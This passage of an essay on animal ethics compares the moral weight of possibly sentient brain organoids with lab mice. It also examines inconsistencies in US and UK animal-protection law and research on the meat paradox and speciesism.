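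Doubling any input doubles the result, but the probability of sentience usually decides the comparison because people's estimates of it differ by a factor of thousands, whereas the laboratory knows how many organoids it will use and for how long. If a sentient organoid would suffer no more intensely than a mouse, the swap can't be worse unless the probability is above 10%. At a probability of 1%, the swap would be worse only if a sentient organoid suffered more than ten times as intensely as a mouse, so a precise estimate of intensity isn't needed. Suffering that intense seems unlikely in such small, simple tissue, but it isn't impossible, since the pain-pathway assembloid, for example, lacks the connections through which a brain dampens pain.

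Intensity matters more to someone who thinks the organoids are probably sentient. The 0.03 in the last row is the ratio of neurons in the largest organoids to neurons in a mouse. On that measure, the swap would not be worse even if the organoids were certainly sentient. But neuron counts have weaknesses, so a committee shouldn't approve the swap based on them alone.

This comparison assumes that both groups suffer for the same length of time, but the durations could differ, and the laboratory can control them. Suppose the mice would suffer for two weeks and the organoids, if sentient, for a year. The swap would then be worse if *p* × *r* exceeded about 0.004, and a 1% probability of sentience would be enough to count against it.

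The table also doesn't show that 1,000 organoids grown by the same method are probably either all sentient or all not. An expected total of 10 therefore means a 99% chance of no suffering and a 1% chance of 1,000 sufferers. Someone who especially wants to avoid the worst outcome might reject the swap even if the probability of sentience is below 10%. On the other hand, the mice will normally die at the end of the experiment, which is a further reason to use organoids if death is bad for a mouse.

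### When large numbers take over

If a company grew a billion organoids, each with a one in a million chance of being sentient, the formula would count them as equivalent to 1,000 mice certain to suffer. Critics object that with large enough numbers, the beings least likely to suffer will dominate every choice. This problem also arises with real populations. People catch between 0.79 and 2.3 trillion wild fish each year, according to figures that Fischer and Sebo cite. Insects and microbes are far more numerous, and we know far less about whether they feel anything. Sebo's "Pascal's bugging" is this objection applied to microbes.

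One reply is to ignore very small probabilities of sentience, as Sebo's threshold of one in a thousand would allow. This would exclude the billion organoids, and perhaps microbes. But a small difference in probability near the threshold would then decide whether a being counts at all, and the problem would remain for fish and bees, whose chance of being sentient is much too high to ignore.

Another response is to deny that pains add up in this way. Fischer considers the objection that no pair of numbers can capture the difference between a small cut and a botched slaughter. He answers that a tool for making decisions does not have to describe suffering fully. Hospitals sort patients into red, yellow and green, which hides most of what is wrong with them but gets the urgent cases seen first. This is a good defence of using a scale, but it does not show that enough small cuts are as bad as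 a botched slaughter. We could consistently hold that no number of minor discomforts outweighs agony. But the suffocation of a trillion fish would not matter any less on this view if suffocation is agony for each of them.

Accounting for duration shrinks some of the enormous totals. As a rough illustration, suppose a trillion fish each suffer for ten minutes as they suffocate, or about 19 million years of suffering in total. If we use Rethink Priorities' median figure for salmon and assume that the fish are as badly off as they can be, this is equivalent on its scale to about a million people being as badly off as a person can be for a year. That is a vast amount of suffering, but other problems could be comparable in size.

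Remote possibilities can also favour humans. Shriver discusses the idea that a brain might contain many conscious subsystems that each matter separately, and that larger brains contain more of them. Hardly anyone believes this, but multiplying its small probability by a large enough number of subsystems could make human interests far outweigh all others. He doubts that such speculation should decide anything, because other unlikely ideas may support the opposite conclusion just as strongly. The same doubt applies to microbes, but less to bees, because some experiments suggest that bees feel, while none suggest that a brain contains many conscious subsystems.

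Our intuitions about large numbers are a poor guide here. In a well-known study that Fischer describes, people were willing to pay about the same to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds. The feeling that a trillion fish can't matter that much may be the same failure to respond to numbers. This doesn't show that the formula is right, but the strangeness of its result isn't enough reason to reject it.

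We could also make decisions without converting different considerations into a common unit. Multi-criteria analysis, which the NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy's *Research Agenda* lists as a topic of forthcoming work, keeps them separate, but Fischer notes that someone still has to decide how to balance them. A committee can make this easier by checking whether its decision would change under any estimate it takes seriously. In the mouse case, supporters of the swap could disagree about whether the organoids' probability of sentience is one in a hundred or one in a million and still approve the swap, provided that the organoids would not suffer for longer or much more intensely than the mice.

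## Inconsistencies in how humans treat animals

Someone who opposes an experiment on an organoid because it might suffer, and then eats a ham sandwich, is open to a charge of inconsistency. The charge has four steps:

1. You protect one being on a certain ground, such as its capacity to suffer.
2. A second being meets that ground at least as well.
3. You do not protect the second being.
4. No other morally relevant difference separates them.

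Anyone who accepts all four claims has to change one of the two verdicts. The argument from species overlap has the same structure and compares infants with animals.

The usual reply rejects step 4 by pointing to a relevant difference, but one can also reject step 1. A man who looks after his dog because he loves her never claimed to do it because she can suffer. He may be wrong to ignore what happens to pigs, but he isn't contradicting himself.

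If dogs and pigs are alike, a country that protects only dogs could become consistent either by protecting its pigs or by opening dog farms. The inconsistency alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The sentience view gives a reason to protect pigs instead of farming dogs, because a sow's distress is bad for her however people treat dogs, and dog farms would add more suffering.

### Dogs and pigs

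*The Moral Standing of Animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2018) describes pigs as cleverer than dogs, partly because pigs have passed a weak version of the mirror test for self-awareness. That is thin evidence for ranking pigs above dogs, but the charge of inconsistency only requires the two animals to be roughly equal in intelligence.

American law treats dogs and pigs very differently. Congress banned the slaughter of dogs and cats for food in 2018, and serious cruelty to a dog is a felony in every state. Anyone who kept a dog for months in a crate too narrow for it to turn around would risk prosecution. But most states exempt common farming practices from their cruelty laws, and most of those states allow farmers to keep pregnant sows in such crates.

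Which animals people eat depends on where and when they live. Some people in China eat dogs, Hindus traditionally do not eat cows, and people in Western countries ate far more horsemeat in the past than they do now. It is very unlikely that each of these customs matches a real difference between the animals.

Rabbits are an even clearer case because the inconsistency occurs within one species. In the United States, a federal welfare law protects laboratory rabbits, and state cruelty laws protect pet rabbits. Neither the federal welfare law nor the federal slaughter law covers rabbits raised for meat. Speciesism can't explain these differences in protection, which depend only on what people want the rabbit for.

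People may prefer dogs to pigs more out of affection than because of a considered view about their moral status. In *Liking but devaluing animals*, Caviola and Capraro (2020) found that people favoured dogs over other animals more strongly when asked to think emotionally than when asked to deliberate. They explain this by suggesting that, on reflection, people give dogs, pigs, chimpanzees and elephants roughly equal moral status, though still less than humans.

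### Animals inside and outside the law

| Law | Animals it covers | Animals or activities it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US Animal Welfare Act (1966) | Warm-blooded animals in laboratories, exhibitions and the pet trade | Rats, mice and birds bred for research; animals farmed for food; all cold-blooded animals |
| US Humane Methods of Slaughter Act (1958) | Cattle, pigs, sheep and other livestock | Chickens, turkeys and fish |
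| UK Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | Vertebrates and cephalopods in laboratories | Crabs and other decapods |
| UK Animal Welfare Act 2006 | Vertebrates in human care, including farmed fish | All invertebrates; the normal course of fishing |
| UK Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 | Vertebrates, cephalopods and decapods, when ministers make policy | The conduct of private people and companies |

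The US Animal Welfare Act protects laboratory hamsters but not laboratory mice, a distinction that isn't based on any claim that hamsters feel more. The US Department of Agriculture had long excluded rats, mice and birds from its rules. It agreed to include them in 2000 to settle a lawsuit, but Congress wrote the exclusion into the Act in 2002. Research organisations had objected to the cost and paperwork of including these animals, which are real considerations but would apply equally to hamsters.

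Mice and rats are the animals that laboratories use most. The US Department of Agriculture counts just under a million research animals a year that are covered by the Animal Welfare Act. In 2021 the veterinarian Larry Carbone estimated that American laboratories use about 111 million rats and mice a year. If he is right, the Act leaves out more than 99% of laboratory animals. Other researchers think his figure is far too high, but even a tenth of it would mean that the Act leaves out more than 90%. Some of the excluded animals are still protected, because laboratories funded by the US Public Health Service must follow a separate policy that covers all vertebrates, but private companies without that funding don't have to follow it.

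The slaughter law has a similar gap. Workers must make a pig insensible to pain before shackling or cutting it, except in religious slaughter. The agriculture department does not count poultry as "livestock", so workers may hang fully conscious chickens upside down by the legs. American plants slaughter more than nine billion chickens a year, against about 130 million pigs and 30-odd million cattle. The law therefore leaves out about 98% of the land animals that Americans kill for food. Scientists accept sentience in birds almost as widely as in mammals. Even if a chicken's pain is less intense than a pig's, that could justify somewhat weaker protection, but it would hardly justify giving chickens no protection under this law.

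In the UK, the 2022 Act recognises crabs as sentient but does not forbid people to hurt them. It set up a committee that reports on whether ministers have properly considered animals' welfare when making policy. The 2006 Act makes it an offence to cause unnecessary suffering, but it covers only vertebrates. Ministers can extend it to invertebrates if scientific evidence satisfies them that the animals can suffer. It's hard to see why the evidence that satisfied Parliament in 2022 would not be enough. British scientists can also experiment on a crab without the licence they would need for an octopus.

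In its December 2025 animal welfare strategy for England, the government called boiling crabs and lobsters alive unacceptable and promised guidance on how to kill them. It also proposed humane slaughter requirements for farmed fish. UK law already required people to spare fish avoidable pain when killing them, but it lacked the detailed stunning rules that apply to cattle and chickens. The experiments on trout do not justify this difference. Fish caught by trawlers have even less protection because the 2006 Act exempts normal fishing, although they may take just as long to suffocate.

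### Laboratories and farms

Researchers worldwide used about 192 million animals in 2015, according to a widely cited estimate. Farmers send more than 80 billion land animals to slaughter each year, over 400 times as many. In Great Britain, laboratories carried out about 2.64 million procedures on animals in 2024, while the UK slaughters roughly a billion chickens a year.

The rules on harm differ too. A British scientist who wants to injure a mouse's nerves needs a personal licence, an approved project and a licensed building, and the regulator weighs the expected harm against the expected benefit. Scientists must also replace animals where possible, reduce the number they use, and refine their methods to cause less suffering (the "3Rs"). Chicken farmers may raise birds that grow so fast that some can barely walk, and they do not have to show that the benefit outweighs the harm.

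With a licence, a scientist can give a mouse cancer or leave it in chronic pain, which no farmer may deliberately do to a pig. An animal in a severe experiment may well suffer more than most farmed animals, but someone has to justify its suffering in advance.

Jackson discusses three principles for animal research from the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and David DeGrazia. The research must be valuable enough to justify the harm, it must cause no unnecessary harm, and the researchers must meet the animals' basic needs. If we apply these principles to farming, most intensive farms in rich countries fail the second, because their customers could eat well without the harm. Many also fail the third, for example by keeping sows in crates where they can't turn round or build a nest.

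Scientists sometimes point out that people who protest against their experiments eat meat. This is a fair criticism of those protesters, but it doesn't justify the experiments, because the experiments and eating meat could both be wrong.

### Organoids and mice

Birch's test of consistency counts against a complete ban on research with possibly sentient organoids. Ishida and colleagues reach the same conclusion by arguing that anyone who accepts harmful research on mice and bees cannot consistently hold that sentience *by itself* justifies banning organoid research.

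The argument works against someone who accepts mouse experiments, but not against someone who would ban experiments on both mice and organoids. It also doesn't show that organoids need no protection, since treating them like mice would mean trying to limit their suffering too.

A technician who sees a mouse hunched in its cage can give it a painkiller or end the experiment, but an organoid cannot show that anything is wrong. This difference seems relevant, and it is a reason to monitor complex organoids more closely than their low probability of sentience would suggest. It does not favor hurting the mouse instead, since people who know a mouse is in pain do not always relieve it.

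The comparison now matters for policy because the US government is trying to replace laboratory animals. In 2022 Congress removed the requirement to test new drugs on animals before human trials. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibody drugs and some others, with organoids among the alternatives. That September the National Institutes of Health announced an $87 million centre to develop standard organoids that work reliably across laboratories.

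The centre's first organoids were to model the liver, lung, heart and intestine. No leading theory except integrated information theory gives any reason to think that a liver organoid could feel, so replacing a mouse with one is an easy choice if researchers can still answer the scientific question. The choice is harder for brain disorders, because we can be less sure that an organoid feels nothing when it models a human brain more closely.

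Calling organoids a "replacement" for animals can also be misleading. Many laboratories grow organoids in a gel extracted from mouse tumours, and researchers still graft organoids into living rodents. Organoids reduce animal use only if the research would otherwise have used animals and making the organoids uses fewer animals than they save.

### The meat paradox

Most people eat animals, though most also dislike the idea of hurting them. The psychologists Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian called this the meat paradox. They suggested that people reduce the discomfort by lowering their regard for the animals they eat.

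In a 2010 experiment, participants ate either dried beef or nuts and then answered questions about animals. Those who ate beef rated a cow's moral status lower, a result *Edible agents with perceptible minds* also reports. According to *Animals Like Us*, eating meat only indirectly lowered people's view of the cow's capacity for pain, by lowering the moral status they gave it. So the experiment is better evidence that eating meat narrows people's concern than that it changes their beliefs about what cows feel.

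In 2012, Bastian, Loughnan and others studied how people's beliefs about animals' minds relate to their willingness to eat them. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated two of their studies with 959 American meat eaters. In one, each person rated eight animals from a list of 32 that ranged from gorillas to houseflies. People tended to be less willing to eat animals they thought had richer minds. The correlation was −0.45, close to the original −0.42, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none.

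This correlation is across animals. When Jacobs and colleagues compared people instead, it was only −0.06, so participants who attributed more mind to animals in general were hardly any less willing to eat them. The result also depends on which animals are included, since another team that used mostly mammals and birds found no link.

The other study was an experiment, so it gives better evidence about causes. Participants saw pictures of a cow and a lamb and read that one would move to another paddock to graze, while the other would go to an abattoir and be sold as meat in supermarkets. They then rated 15 of each animal's mental capacities from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.81 for the animal that would live and 4.66 for the one that people would eat. The sample was large enough that this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but 0.15 points is too small to explain much of why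 people eat these animals.

People can also avoid the conflict by not thinking about the animal. *The Meat Paradox, Omnivore's Akrasia, and Animal Ethics* describes how marketing helps by selling meat without heads, hair or eyes. This avoidance seems more likely to explain most meat eating than a small change in beliefs about lambs' minds.

These studies help somewhat in deciding which verdict to change. If learning that an animal is food lowers people's estimate of its mental capacities, the lower estimate is less trustworthy, because whether a lamb will be slaughtered has no bearing on what it can feel. We should correct for this bias when someone defends eating pigs by claiming they feel less than dogs. But the correction would be small, and it doesn't affect the position of someone who accepts that pigs suffer and eats them anyway.

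### Measuring speciesism

Caviola and colleagues wanted to know whether people value animals less because of species alone. They gave 27 statements to 1,108 Americans and kept six that fitted together statistically as a scale. The six include "Morally, animals always count for less than humans" and statements about circuses, medical experiments and legal rights for chimpanzees. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7, and the average was 3.64, slightly below the midpoint of 4. When 333 people took the test again four weeks later, their two scores correlated at 0.88, so the scale measures something stable.

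It's less clear that it measures speciesism. Shelly Kagan thinks persons count for more because of their minds, so he could agree that animals always count for less without caring about species. A person could also oppose circuses out of pity for elephants and still think that humans matter more just because they are human.

In a further study of 242 people, higher speciesism scores correlated with sexism (0.41), racism (0.32) and homophobia (0.17). The link with racism disappeared once the researchers controlled for a general preference for social hierarchies. They conclude that speciesism is psychologically a prejudice like the others. That may be true of many people who favour humans, but it doesn't refute Bernard Williams's argument for doing so, because an argument can be sound even if many people who accept its conclusion are prejudiced.

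People who scored low on speciesism were more likely to think eating animals is wrong, but the correlation was only about −0.35. Many people seem to reject speciesism in general but make an exception for eating meat.

The trade-off experiments separate species from mental ability more clearly. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) asked 250 Americans to imagine a lethal disease and enough medicine for one patient. The patients were chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans, and participants read that all of them could suffer equally.

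| Human patient | Chimpanzee patient | Save the human | Either is equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher capacity | Lower capacity | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Higher capacity | Higher capacity | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Lower capacity | Higher capacity | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |

Mental capacity made some difference, but two-thirds of participants still chose the human when the chimpanzee had the more advanced mind. In a second study, which included imaginary chimpanzees at least as clever as typical humans, the share who chose a less capable human fell to 53.3%, and 28.9% chose the chimpanzee.

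Participants also gave mental capacity different weight depending on the species. When both patients were chimpanzees, 48% would save the more capable one, but only 32.4% would when both were human. If capacity matters, it should matter in both cases. Arguing that all humans share a status that makes such differences irrelevant would again rely on species.

As with Regan's lifeboat, someone who would save the human need not think it acceptable to infect the chimpanzee.

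### What children think

In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks and Caviola (2021) told 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 adults about two sinking boats, only one of which they could save. When one boat held a person and the other a dog, 85% of adults chose to save the person and 8% the dog. Only 35% of children chose the person, 28% chose the dog, and the rest couldn't decide. With a pig instead of a dog, 57% of children and 93% of adults chose the person.

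The gap between children and adults widened when more dogs were at stake. Given a choice between one person and 100 dogs, 71% of the children chose to save the dogs, while 61% of the adults chose to save the person. The phrase "almost all adults" in the paper's abstract overstates the adult result. The results were similar in a smaller study that asked what someone who always does the right thing would do, so the children were not just naming their favourites.

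Children and adults gave similar ratings of how intelligent humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel, so different beliefs about animals' minds do not explain why children favour humans over animals less than adults do. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, tested this further in the United States and Spain with a story about magical snow that had made some people and some monkeys much cleverer than others. Even when the person and the monkey were equally clever, children in both countries favoured the person less than adults did. But the American children, unlike adults, showed no preference for the cleverer of two people, so they may give less weight to intelligence as well as to species.

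The researchers plausibly suggest that children acquire the strong preference for humans from the society around them. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* mentions similar results from Poland, which show that the preference isn't peculiar to America. But learning a belief from society doesn't make it false, since children also have to learn that slavery is wrong. And few critics of speciesism would want a lifeboat crew to act like the children who couldn't decide and so left a person to drown.

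### What the defences can justify

People who treat similar animals differently often have something to say for themselves, and some of it is good.

**Special relationships.** An owner has taken on a duty to her dog, which gives her a reason to pay for its operation before helping a stranger's pig. That duty justifies extra care for pets, but not keeping a sow in a crate. It may even count against the crate, because the farmer has also taken charge of an animal that depends on him entirely. Relationships also don't explain why the law covers hamsters but not mice. They matter a little for organoids, since Ishida and colleagues report that some people feel a personal connection to organoids grown from their own cells. That is a reason to respect donors' wishes, but not to let a mouse suffer in the organoid's place.

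**Human need** is the best defence of treating laboratories and farms differently, and it favours the laboratory. Some animal experiments lead to treatments that people cannot get in another way, whereas most people in rich countries can live well without meat. An Arctic hunter or a poor family with a few goats does need meat, which can justify killing an animal that a city dweller should leave alone. Need doesn't justify excluding mice bred for research from the US Animal Welfare Act, since publicly funded laboratories already manage to protect them. It supports using either an organoid or a mouse, depending on which would answer the medical question.

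**Reciprocity** does not justify the difference in treatment within any of the four pairs. Carl Cohen denied animals rights because they cannot take part in a moral community. This can't justify treating a dog differently from a pig, or a hamster from a mouse, since none of them can take part in one. A looser version holds that we owe more to animals that do something for us. That might explain a pension for a retired guide dog, but by the same standard laboratory mice and farmed chickens, which are killed for our benefit, should be among the best-treated animals.

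One possible defence is moral pluralism, the view that morality has several grounds and suffering is only one of them. Caviola (2020) discusses a view Robert Nozick considered, that humans have rights no calculation can override, while animals' interests may be weighed against one another. Judith Jarvis Thomson similarly thought it permissible to kill one chicken to save five. This gives a coherent reason to experiment on mice but never on unwilling people. It doesn't justify treating dogs differently from pigs, or chickens differently from cattle, because it allows the interests of all four to be weighed. Most intensive farms would also be hard to justify if animals' interests were weighed honestly.

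A pluralist can also treat killing and suffering as separate wrongs. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (Myers, Preston and Sanborn, 2025) reports three studies, with 472 participants, in which people thought torturing an animal was worse than killing it, whereas for humans the difference shrank or reversed. Bentham held something like this view. It could justify eating a pig that had lived well and died painlessly, and so a law that allowed the slaughter of pigs, but not keeping pigs in crates or hanging conscious chickens by their legs.

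Gradual reform can justify some inconsistencies, because legislators cannot fix everything at once and protecting some animals now is better than protecting none until all can be covered. This is a reasonable defence of the UK's treatment of crabs, provided that the government keeps its promises. The American exclusion of mice is harder to defend this way, because Congress was blocking a reform that was about to happen. The lag in protecting poultry, which dates back to the 1958 slaughter law, can be excused only while someone is trying to end it.

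Gradual reform also raises the question of which changes governments should make first. A government that used organoids to reduce the number of mice in laboratories would make a modest improvement, even if it did nothing about farming. One that banned neural organoids first and allowed the mouse experiments to continue would be protecting organoids, which are less likely to suffer, ahead of mice, which certainly can.
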